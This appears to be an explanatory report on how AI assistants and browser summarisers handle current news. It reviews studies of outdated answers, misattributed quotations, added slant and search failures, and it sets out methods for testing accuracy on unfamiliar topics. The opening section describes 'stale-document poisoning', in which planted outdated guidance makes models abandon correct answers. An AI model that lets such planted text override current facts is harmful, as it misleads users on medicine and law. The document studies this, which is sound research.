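A model that nearly always follows the text it is given will also follow text that is no longer correct. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (*Stale-Document Poisoning*, 2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance in medicine, law, software or the rules of online platforms had been reversed. One was the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end a 40-year-old doctrine of deference to federal agencies. The researchers first asked a model about the current guidance. If it answered correctly, they asked again with a short statement of the old guidance in the prompt.

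In medicine, the outdated statement made GPT-5.5 give up 74 of its 83 correct answers. The effect was smaller in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and platform rules (2 of 15), though those samples are small. GPT-5.5 had initially given the current answer to at least 92% of the questions in every field, so high initial accuracy did not prevent these errors.

The researchers also varied the instruction for two small open models from 2024. When the prompt included the old medical guidance and its date, but no instruction to follow it, Llama 3.1 8B lost 30% of its correct answers and Qwen 2.5 7B lost 37%. When the researchers also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they had learned, the losses rose to 66% and 75%. With the same instruction, a statement of the current guidance corrected 97% to 100% of the wrong answers that six open models had given from memory.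 Following the text is therefore very useful when it is newer than the model's knowledge, but harmful when it is older.

The models could use an expiry date but seldom worked out from ordinary dates that a text might be obsolete. In 50 cases, Ahmed and colleagues showed four open models the same old guidance twice, changing only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. On one date the guidance still applied, and on the other it had lapsed. Qwen 2.5 72B switched to the right answer in 6 of the 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B in 7. When the prompt included the guidance's expiry date, Qwen switched in all 50 cases and Llama in at least 47. This part of the study did not include current models, which may do better.

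News articles almost never indicate how long their facts will stay true. A 2018 report that calls Jean-Claude Juncker president of the European Commission was correct when published, and a faithful summary should repeat the title. The summary misleads only readers who take it for current news, and including the article's date would prevent most of the confusion. An AI assistant answering a question about the present has a harder task because it must decide whether an old report still applies. It may also have to choose between conflicting reports. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) found in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* that for about 25% of questions with a single correct answer, the top ten Google results supported more than one answer.

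## When an assistant must find the news itself

To answer a question about the news, an AI assistant has to decide whether to search the web, then write a query, choose and read pages, and write an answer with links to its sources. Later steps usually don't correct an early mistake. For example, if the assistant chooses the wrong page, its answer will be wrong even if it summarizes that page perfectly.

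All of this is harder when the event is new. On the morning after Aldmouth council's vote, perhaps one or two pages report it, and most pages that mention the road charge were written when it was only a proposal.

### From the question to the answer

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, collected failures at each of these steps for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that this was a misconception, possibly from science fiction films. But two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. Gemini gave no sources, so it may have answered without searching.

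If the assistant does search, a vague question can lead it to use articles from the wrong period. ChatEurope (2026), a news site run by European media organisations, has a chatbot that searches only its partners' articles and received almost 90,000 messages between July 2025 and October 2026. Its team found that the chatbot answers best when a question names a topic, a place and a period, and that with more general questions it is more likely to use articles from a different period than the user had in mind.

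A relevant page can be out of date. Copilot told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) explains that this answer matched the 2023 CBC article Copilot cited, but that Sweden had joined in 2024.

When a search finds nothing, an assistant may take that as evidence that an event didn't happen. Perplexity found no report on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the site, he had not. If an assistant reasoned the same way on the morning after the Aldmouth vote and its search returned no results, it would report that the council had not voted.

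Assistants can give outdated information even when they find an up-to-date page. Gemini described Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility months after it had happened, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one account, which is especially misleading when a story is still developing.

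### Answering without a search

Alessa and colleagues tested how models judge news that they cannot look up. They paired about 2,800 descriptions of real news from after the models' knowledge cutoffs with negated versions, and asked the models whether each version was true. A pair counted as correct only if the model accepted the true version and rejected the negated one. Llama 3 8B got 21% of the pairs right, compared with 26% for news from 2016 to 2020. Llama 3.2 3B got 13%, compared with 19% for the older news.

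The drop is small, and the scores on older news were already very poor. Random guessing would get both halves of a pair right 25% of the time, so neither model clearly beat chance even on events before its cutoff. The old and new items also came from different collections, so the cutoff may not explain the whole difference. These are small models from 2024, and the result mainly shows that such models cannot check news from memory, whatever its date.

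An assistant needs some idea of when its knowledge ends to tell whether it needs to search. Developers do not always publish a cutoff date, and a published date may not match what the model learned. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates the real cutoff by asking a model about dated news events and finding the date after which its answers become clearly worse.

Larger models can guess recent news surprisingly well. In *LIVENEWSBENCH*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) asked models without internet access about events in November and December 2025. GPT-5.2 answered 21.5% of the questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 20.5%. One question asked which US agency had attacked a dock in Venezuela allegedly used for loading drug-smuggling boats. Many leading models correctly guessed the CIA because of its long history of covert operations abroad.

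That guess was right, but a reader could not have distinguished it from a report. Without the internet, GPT-5.2 also scored 72.2% on FreshQA, an older test whose questions stay the same while their answers change. A high score on such a test is weak evidence of how well an assistant searches.

### Finding same-day news

The largest test of assistants on very recent news ran for 14 days in February 2026. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected each day's top articles from six BBC services: US and Canada, French for Africa, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions a day for each service, in the language of the articles. Each question had five possible answers and was about a detail such as a figure, a place or a date, for example which city had hosted the second round of peace talks between Ukraine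 and Russia.

Six chatbots with web search answered all 2,100 questions, usually within a day of publication. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older, smaller GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash's lead over Grok 4 means little, since Gemini wrote the questions. Four of the six scored above 90% on events too recent to be in their training data, far better than the roughly 60% that the best systems reached on a similar test in 2022.

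Nearly all of this depended on search. Without it, accuracy on the US and Canadian questions fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. That is still well above the 20% expected from guessing, partly because many questions were about new developments in stories the models had already encountered.

Multiple-choice tests overstate chatbots' accuracy, because a real user doesn't supply the right answer along with four wrong ones. On one day in April 2026, the researchers asked the same questions with and without the options. Accuracy was 86.9% with them and about 71% without. The better models lost less (11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 13 for Grok 4), and the ranking stayed the same. Users who type their own questions will probably get results closer to the lower figures.

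LiveNewsBench questions have no answer options, and they are harder because each requires facts from several articles. Zhang and colleagues took events from Wikipedia's daily list of news, gathered about five articles on each, and had GPT-5.1 write a question whose answer was not in any one article. They kept a question only if GPT-5.1 reached the same answer again from the articles. A person then checked the remaining questions and rejected about 15%. In the main test, a model could make up to five searches and open up to five pages for each of 200 questions.

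DeepSeek V3.2 did best with 84.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 with 82.0% each. GPT-5.2 scored 74.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 60.5% and the small Llama 3.1 8B only 11.0%. These scores depend heavily on the search software. GPT-5.2 rose to 90.0% when it used OpenAI's own search service instead of the researchers' version, while Claude fell to 40.0% with Anthropic's. The companies disclose too little about these services for anyone to explain the difference. Knowing which model a product uses is therefore little help in predicting how well it will find the news.

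Claude answered 53.5% of the questions correctly when it could search only once and 79.0% when it could search three times. Its score reached 82.0% with five searches but fell to 67.0% with seven. Some open models gained far more from extra searches, partly because they often broke the rules when allowed only one and so failed the question.

The models also relied more on the short extracts in the search results than on the pages themselves. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.4 searches per question but opened 0.6 pages, whereas DeepSeek opened 2.6. Reading more pages may have helped DeepSeek, but it cannot fully explain the differences in scores, because GPT-4.1 opened as few pages as Gemini and scored 12 points higher. Relying on extracts is risky for news because an extract may leave out the article's date or a later correction.

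LiveNewsBench does not test one of the main difficulties of new events, because Zhang and colleagues excluded questions whose answers might change, such as the death toll of an ongoing disaster.

### When the search finds the wrong page

Suzgun and colleagues had three model judges sort the chatbots' 1,497 wrong answers by cause:

| What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search found no page, or none with enough relevant content | 38.8% |
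| The chatbot used a related page with different details | 32.7% |
| The answer was in a form that the software could not score | 9.2% |
| The model's own reasoning or beliefs overrode the evidence | 8.2% |
| A fact was attached to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5% |
| The chatbot misread the right page | 3.3% |
| The chatbot confused dates or gave outdated information | 1.8% |
| A qualifier was lost, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

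All three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, so the shares are approximate, but the overall pattern is clear enough. More than 70% of the errors came from finding the wrong material or none, and very few from misreading the right page. In browser summaries, by contrast, most faults arose in condensing the page. Outdated information is probably more common than the table shows, because a related page with different details is often an earlier report.

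When a chatbot answers from a related page instead of the article the question was based on, the error is hard to spot because the answer matches a real source. A BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. English-language shipping sources put the share at 10% to 12%, and chatbots that found those sources gave their figure instead. The researchers marked this wrong because the question was about the article's figure. Some of the errors they counted are therefore disagreements between sources, and the chatbots' answer might have been more useful to a reader who wanted the best estimate rather than the BBC's.

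Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. Average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services. Without GPT-4o mini, accuracy was about 84% in Hindi and between 92% and 95% in the others. French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish were all within 2.4 points of English, so the chatbots had no general difficulty with languages other than English.

Suzgun and colleagues blame the gap on search more than on the models' Hindi, which was fluent. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, though English Wikipedia made up only 3.1% of citations. But the researchers sent every question from US servers, and search engines adjust results to location, so someone in India might have received more Hindi pages. BBC Hindi also publishes more local, transport and education stories, which were difficult in every language. Comparing stories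 on the same topic narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Failed searches were concentrated in local news, such as incidents in villages and decisions by local officials. Aldmouth's road charge would be a typical hard case, since only one small newspaper may have reported it. BBC stories are easier to find than most, so these accuracy figures are probably too high for local news in general.

Some chatbots also cannot use the publisher that has the story. The BBC tells many AI companies not to use crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, on its site. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while GPT-5, GPT-4o mini and Claude almost never did. Suzgun and colleagues suspect that the difference is partly due to how far each company respects such restrictions. Claude still got 90% of the answers right because other outlets had reported the same facts. If the Aldmouth paper blocked crawlers,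 there might be no other outlet with the story.

### Questions that contain a mistake

People often misremember the news they ask about. For four days, Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in each of the 25 US and Canadian questions and added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". In one example, the BBC had reported that the nine people killed by an avalanche were a group of friends and three guides. The altered question asked who the six survivors were, and one of the options was the description of the dead.

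| Chatbot | Correct on ordinary questions, all services | Correct on altered questions | Noticed the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |

GPT-5 scored little better than the 17% expected from guessing. While reasoning, Claude noticed most of the mistakes but often chose a wrong answer anyway. This may be less of a problem in conversation, where a chatbot can give an answer and then point out the mistake. The test used only 100 questions per chatbot, all in English, and the researchers had designed the changes to mislead.

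A test based on false stories already in circulation gave a more encouraging result. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published it in August 2026, using 30 false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran. The claims first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so many were probably too recent to be in the chatbots' training data. For instance, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, and the testers asked the chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it. Every chatbot rejected the premise, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*.

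On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three quarters of the time. They probably did better than in the altered-question test because fact-checkers respond to propaganda that spreads widely, and a search can find what they publish. Nobody had published a correction of the mistakes that Suzgun and colleagues invented. The chatbots in the NPR test could also explain their answers instead of picking a letter, and some may have been newer models.

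The AI summaries above search results did worse. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the false stories, Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers.

NPR also compared the AI answers with ordinary search links. An AI answer failed if it did not challenge the false story at all, while a page of links was judged more leniently and failed only if all its relevant links gave false information. The chatbots still failed less often than the links, but the AI summaries failed more often. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. The first objection is fair for everyday use, but a false story is most likely to come up in a search soon after it starts to spread, when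 the fewest corrections are available.

### What journalists found in complete answers

Questions with one correct answer cannot show whether an assistant alters a quotation or adds an opinion. The EBU study is the broadest assessment of complete answers to news questions. It involved 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. In late May and early June 2025, each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and some added their own. The shared questions came from searches by the public, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?".

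Altogether, 271 journalists rated just over 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They used five criteria: accuracy, including that of quotations; whether the cited sources supported the claims; whether the answer distinguished opinion from fact; whether the assistant had added its own opinions to a broadcaster's reporting; and whether the answer gave enough context for someone new to the subject. On each criterion, they rated the answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

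On the common questions, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. The main results for significant issues were:

| Assistant | Any criterion | Factual accuracy, apart from quotations | Sourcing | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 20% | 24% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 18% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 14% | 72% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 16% | 15% | 10% |
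| All four | 45% | 17% | 31% | 14% |

Including quotations raises the overall share with significant accuracy problems from 17% to 20%. Gemini had the fewest problems with facts other than quotations but by far the most with sources. Without Gemini, the headline figure would be about 34% instead of 45%.

Gemini's sourcing may have looked worse because every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to check, such as "according to CBC News" without a link to CBC. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have been responding to the request only by naming the broadcaster. Someone who asked the same question without naming a broadcaster might see fewer of these claims.

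Outdated information was one of the most common errors. More than a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that he was still pope, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. The assistants had particular trouble with fast-moving stories. 47% of the answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Several answers about the earthquake mentioned an early estimate of over 10,000 deaths without making clear that it came from a forecasting model.

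Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. During a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, a union leader told the BBC that members could not afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Perplexity's answer quoted the leader as objecting to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". This wording would be acceptable as a paraphrase, but it is false as a direct quotation. A check that only compares meanings would probably miss the error.

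The study tested neutrality by checking whether an assistant added slant that its source did not have. In 6% of the answers that drew on a participating broadcaster, the assistant added a significant opinion or value judgment that a reader could take for the broadcaster's own. ChatGPT cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF for the claim that Trump's methods of setting tariffs were "simplistic, even flawed", words RTBF had not used. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, when SVT had only reported the criticism.

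Leaving out context can mislead just as much. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, which suggests that it affected about one in nine events. According to the source, scientists had studied only 29 of the events in detail and found an effect in 25 of those.

The ratings varied widely between broadcasters. One found significant issues in 26% of answers, and another in 67%. The study was not designed to compare countries or languages. Each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers to the common questions, and some may have been stricter than others. The organisers also have a stake in the result, because the EBU campaigns for stronger rules on how AI companies use news. They reduced this problem by publishing the criteria and hiding the assistants' names, but a panel from outside the industry would be more convincing.

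### Whether assistants have improved

The BBC had run a similar study in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of answers the BBC rated as having a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Problems with separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%, and problems with context from 22% to 13%. The fall in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be due to chance, since the BBC rated only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second.

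The assistants improved even though the second round used free versions and the first had used paid versions of three of the four. But the second set of questions may have been easier, because fewer of them concerned stories that were still developing. The organisers had to choose the questions earlier because they had so many broadcasters to coordinate.

In October 2025, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later round appears to have been published. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the October 2025 figures the following summer. Those figures describe products that ran on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which developers have since replaced several times. The tests from 2026 suggest that current assistants find facts more reliably, but none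 of those tests repeats the journalists' checks on quotations and added opinion.

### Why the browser audit looks so much better

The 45% is well above the figure in the browser audit by Xia and colleagues, where only about 17% of sentences contradicted the article or went beyond it. The studies differ mainly in the task. The browsers had the right page open, and sourcing problems, the largest category in the EBU study, can hardly arise with only one source.

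The two studies also differ in that Xia and colleagues scored sentences, while the journalists rated whole answers. In the audit, nearly three quarters of the summaries had at least one sentence that the article did not fully support. This is higher than the EBU's main figure of 45% because the audit counted even harmless additions as faults, while the EBU figure includes only significant issues. The closest EBU figure is the 81% of answers with an issue of any kind.

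### Whether the links support the answer

Links are supposed to let readers catch such errors. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly.

Assistants now cite sources much more often, but the number of links is a poor guide to quality. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, GPT-5 gave at least one link in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro gave links in 84.7% of its answers and was right 93.7% of the time. In the EBU study, Perplexity listed nine VRT pages under an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico but referred to only three. The others included articles on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak in 2012.

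Few readers would notice an error. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that across 27 markets, only 4% of people say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. Those who do click through may still miss the error, since some journalists in the EBU study needed several hours to check a single answer.

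## How to test whether accuracy and neutrality fall on unfamiliar topics

To test whether a model's summaries get worse on unfamiliar topics, a researcher needs to have the same model summarise two sets of articles that differ only in how familiar their topics are to the model. If the unfamiliar articles are also longer, harder or from another newspaper, any of these could explain a difference in errors. Each summary needs separate scores for faithfulness and slant.

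No published study appears to have tested whether models slant the news more when it is new to them. Alessa and colleagues come closest, but they measured changes of tone only in summaries of older interviews, not of post-cutoff news. Huang and colleagues compared political events with non-political ones, not familiar events with unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliarity could reduce slant, because a model with little training data about a dispute has few associations to add and might stay close to the article's wording. It could also increase slant, because the model might fall back on a similar dispute that its training data covers better, and describe a foreign party as if it were the American party it most resembles.

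### Four ways to make a topic unfamiliar

| Design | What it tests | What else could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Articles from before and after the cutoff | Real news that the model has not trained on | The news agenda, outlets, article length and difficulty |
| Swapped names | A conflict with one stored fact | Odd passages, and associations with the new name |
| News from little-covered places | Scarce training text, whatever the date | Language, outlet, subject and amount of background |
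| Invented events | News that no model has trained on | Machine-written prose and implausible stories |

Comparing summaries of articles from before and after a model's training cutoff, as TempoSum does, is closest to what readers experience. Pairing each new article with an older one of similar length, from the same outlet and on the same subject, removes some of the other differences between the two periods. Difficulty is harder to match, but a second model with a later cutoff can help. Suppose an older model contradicts the article in 2% of summary sentences on old news and 6% on new news, while a newer model trained on news from both periods goes from 2% to 4% on the same articles. The newer model's two-point rise suggests that the later articles are harder. If harder articles affect both models equally, unfamiliarity would account for about two points of the older model's four-point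 rise.

Swapping names is the best way to isolate a knowledge conflict but is less useful for measuring slant, because replacing one politician with another also changes the model's associations. Real events also seldom change only a name. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, point out that some tests of this kind alter facts that can no longer change. One gives Elizabeth II, who died in 2022, a new husband from 2034 to 2044. A model that rejects such a claim may still summarise ordinary news correctly.

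News from little-covered places tests a different kind of unfamiliarity. But a report on a village council in Malawi will probably differ from one on a London borough in much more than how often the place appears in training data. It may come from another outlet, be written in another language, and explain more or less of the background. Comparing one news agency's reports on the same kind of event, such as mayoral elections, in famous cities and obscure towns would reduce these differences.

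Invented events give the researcher the most control. Li and Goyal built a collection of them to study how models learn from further training, and the same method could supply articles to summarise. They used GPT-4o to choose 1,000 well-known people, companies, landmarks and other subjects, find a current fact about each that could plausibly change, and invent a series of events that changed it. GPT-4o then wrote five news articles about each change. Only about 10% of the changes were swaps of a single detail. Li and Goyal kept a change only if the models under test marked the old fact as true and the new one as false, which removed roughly 30% of the candidates.

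That last check would improve any of the four designs, because it tests a particular model's knowledge directly instead of inferring it from a date. Invented events could also be used to test for slant, since a researcher could write left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning reports of the same event. But GPT-4o's prose may be easier to summarise than a reporter's, and developers may train later models on the articles once they are published. A drop with both invented events and matched real articles would be much more convincing than a drop with only one.

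### Finding where a model's knowledge ends

A before-and-after test also depends on knowing the model's training cutoff, and published cutoff dates are only approximate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that developers publish these dates to tell users when answers may become unreliable, not to guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. The real cutoff can be a few months after the stated one. The release date is a safer dividing line, though a company can still change a model that runs on its own servers.

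A model's knowledge can also decline well before its stated cutoff. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4's answers to questions about the news averaged 1.25 out of 2 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Its stated cutoff of January 2025 matches only the second drop. Scores for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, dropped for events from September 2023, about ten months before its stated cutoff.

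A model's answer about its own cutoff can be wrong. Grok 4 gave November 2023, which is about a year too early according to both its developer and the test by Pęzik and colleagues. Users in an OpenAI forum thread, *Stealth Model Swap?*, found that GPT-5.5 gave June 2024, while the documentation lists 1 December 2025.

The safest choice is to take familiar articles from before the model's knowledge first drops and unfamiliar ones from after its release, leaving out the period between. For a model like Claude Sonnet 4, that means a gap of more than two years, during which the news agenda may change a great deal, so matching the articles by subject and outlet becomes more important.

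### The browser audit's topic breakdown

In the browser audit, Xia and colleagues sorted their 13,777 articles into 19 topics. Average accuracy varied less by topic (80.7% for guns to 85.7% for courts) than by browser (76.6% to 88.3%) or by outlet (79.0% for Fox News to 87.0% for Reason).

Some of the differences between topics are probably due to chance. The researchers compared 18 topics with a miscellaneous group, controlling for browser, outlet and length, and five differed significantly at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 18 comparisons, and none of the five would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

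World affairs is the closest category the audit has to an unfamiliar topic. It had the second-lowest accuracy, 81.1%, and includes gangs in Haiti, an earthquake in Myanmar and fighting in Congo and Sudan. But it also includes British, Chinese and Canadian politics, which must have appeared many times in the models' training data. After adjustment for browser, outlet and length, its accuracy differs from the miscellaneous group's by only about one percentage point. The category is too mixed for these results to count as evidence about accuracy on obscure places.

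Slant varied more from topic to topic. The table shows how often the summary of a slanted article was closer to neutral, averaged across browsers:

| Topic | Left-leaning articles toned down | Right-leaning articles toned down |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 16% | 36% |
| Gender and diversity | 19% | 25% |
| Abortion | 29% | 36% |
| Economy | 32% | 29% |
| Religion | 30% | 26% |
| Guns | 36% | 28% |
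| Israel and the Middle East | 45% | 33% |

Neutral articles on the first three topics were also more likely to get a left-leaning summary than a right-leaning one (14% versus 3% for gender and diversity). Xia and colleagues connect this pattern with issue ownership, the public's tendency to associate certain issues with one party or to trust that party on them. Summaries tended to shift left on Democratic issues and right on Republican ones. Immigration is an exception, since summaries shifted strongly left even though it is traditionally a Republican issue.

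American media cover all of these subjects heavily, so slant can vary this much for reasons other than unfamiliarity. If the unfamiliar articles happened to include more immigration stories than the familiar ones, a leftward shift in the summaries could look like an effect of unfamiliarity when the subject caused it. Matching articles by topic is therefore even more important for measuring slant than for measuring accuracy.

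Differences between topics can easily be mistaken for effects of unfamiliarity. The odds that a summary would tone down an article's ideological slant were 1.9 times as high for world affairs as for the miscellaneous group, and 2.6 times as high for Russia and Ukraine. But they were also 2.8 times as high for US courts and 2.2 times as high for Trump's legal cases, which are among the most familiar subjects in the collection.

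The judge may also cause some of the differences. *Media Bias Detector* (2025), which describes a tool for labelling news coverage with language models, reports that the labelling model associated climate change and women's healthcare with Democrats, and immigration and crime with Republicans, whatever the article argued. A judge may have no such associations for an issue that is new to it and choose "centre" more often, which would make both the article and its summary look more neutral. Comparing the labels of articles about the same event is more informative than relying on any single label, and the same should apply to comparing an article with its summary.

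### Which articles were new to the browsers

The audit's articles date from January 2024 to June 2025, but the browsers summarised them in February and March 2026. Whether any of the articles postdate the models' training data depends on the model versions, which Xia and colleagues do not name.

Chrome's assistant has the easiest knowledge cutoff to estimate. Google's *The new era of browsing* says the assistant was built on Gemini 3, and Thurrott's *Google Issues Major Updates to Gemini in Chrome* says that update began on 28 January 2026, more than a month before the audit's first Chrome run. Google's Chinese developer documentation, *Gemini 3 Pro 预览版*, gives a cutoff of January 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro, as does Android Authority. Google does not specify which version of Gemini 3 Chrome uses. If that version has the same cutoff, the articles from February to June 2025 were new to it. Those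 five months are part of an 18-month collection and would contain about 3,800 articles if the collection is spread evenly.

It is less certain which model Edge ran during the audit. The researchers used an institutional subscription to Copilot. In December 2025, Microsoft (2025) described GPT-5 as the default model in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, but it announced separately that GPT-5.2 was starting to reach licensed users of Microsoft 365 Copilot on the day of its release. Neither announcement settles the question. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 has a cutoff of 31 August 2025, so all of the articles could have been in its training data. GPT-5 is older, so some of the later articles were probably new to it. The model behind Comet is unknown.

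The topic breakdown therefore shows that the browsers were about equally accurate on a range of well-covered political subjects, many of which they may have seen in training, but not how accurate they would be on very recent news. It could also hide a sizeable drop in accuracy. If Chrome had been 78% accurate on articles from before its cutoff and 73% on later ones, its average would still have been the 76.6% that the audit found. Comparing topics would not reveal this drop if each topic had a similar mix of dates.

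Xia and colleagues have published their data, so someone could compare Chrome's results on articles from before and after January 2025. If Edge used GPT-5.2, it could serve as the comparison, because any fall in its accuracy on the later articles would show how much harder those articles were. This would test both accuracy and slant with little work, but Google and Microsoft would need to confirm which models they used.

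### When the judge finds the topic unfamiliar too

The audit's judges probably had no such disadvantage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* page gives a cutoff of 1 December 2025 for the accuracy judge, and the slant judge was GPT-5.2, so both cutoffs come after the last article. In a test on last week's news, however, the events would be missing from the judge's training data as well as the summariser's. The judge might flag a correct sentence because the new mayor's name conflicts with the one in its training data. On familiar news, it might accept a detail that the article doesn't support because that detail was in its training data. Both mistakes would make summaries of unfamiliar news look worse than summaries of familiar news.

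The size of the effect follows from two properties of the judge. The detection rate is the share of faulty sentences it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of good sentences it flags:

observed error rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

Suppose 5% of sentences are faulty, and the judge detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags 3% of the correct ones. The observed error rate is then 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.03, or 7.4%. If the judge wrongly flags 6% of correct sentences on unfamiliar news, the observed rate rises to 10.2%, even though the summaries are no worse.

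Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. It solves the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

This gives (7.35 − 3) / (90 − 3) for the familiar articles and (10.2 − 6) / (90 − 6) for the unfamiliar ones, both of which equal 5%. The judge's two rates have to come from a calibration set, a sample of sentences that people and the judge have both labelled.

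Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the calibration set has a different share of faulty sentences from the test set, as long as the judge's detection and false alarm rates stay the same. Those rates may change on unfamiliar topics. If the researcher applied the familiar articles' false alarm rate of 3% to the unfamiliar ones, the corrected rate would be (10.2 − 3) / (90 − 3), or 8.3%. The correction would then increase the false rise from 2.9 points in the uncorrected results to 3.3.

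Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology exam questions. The judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other, so using one calibration for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was the worse one. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's detection rate minus its false alarm rate separately for each group. The smaller this difference is, the more the correction magnifies any mistake in the calibration. Doing this for news would require people to label sentences from both the familiar and the unfamiliar articles.

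A small calibration set can also produce impossible results, such as negative error rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommended titles that don't exist in a catalogue, three of four corrected rates for one collection were below zero because one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labelled cases. The corrected rate in the example above would also be negative if the judge flagged 2% of sentences and the researcher had estimated its false alarm rate at 3%.

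Even a fairly large calibration set leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose people label 880 sentences from each group, 717 good and 163 faulty, as in the audit's whole check, and the judge then labels an unlimited number. With the false alarm rates of 3% and 6% used above, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points for the difference between the groups. Nearly all of that margin comes from uncertainty about the false alarm rates, so labelling more good sentences would help far more than labelling more faulty ones.

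### How many summaries a test needs

In the audit, 2.5% of sentences contradicted the article. Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 5% on unfamiliar news, at the usual 5% level of significance. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of independent sentences needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

which comes to about 900. Sentences from the same summary are not independent, though, because a confusing article can cause several errors at once. With m sentences in each summary and a correlation of r between them, the researcher has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × r. For ten sentences and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so each group needs about 1,700 sentences, or 170 summaries.

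These figures hold only if every label is correct. A judge that detects 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 3% of the good sentences would flag 5.2% and 7.4% of sentences when the true fault rates are 2.5% and 5%. The gap is smaller and both rates are higher, so the same test would need about 3,700 sentences, or 370 summaries, in each group.

Testing for slant takes more articles than testing for accuracy, because each summary gets only one label. In the audit, about 5% of neutral articles received a slanted summary. Detecting a rise to 10% would take about 430 neutral articles in each group, even if the judge made no mistakes. Only 61% of the audit's articles were neutral, so a similar collection would need about 700 articles in each group.

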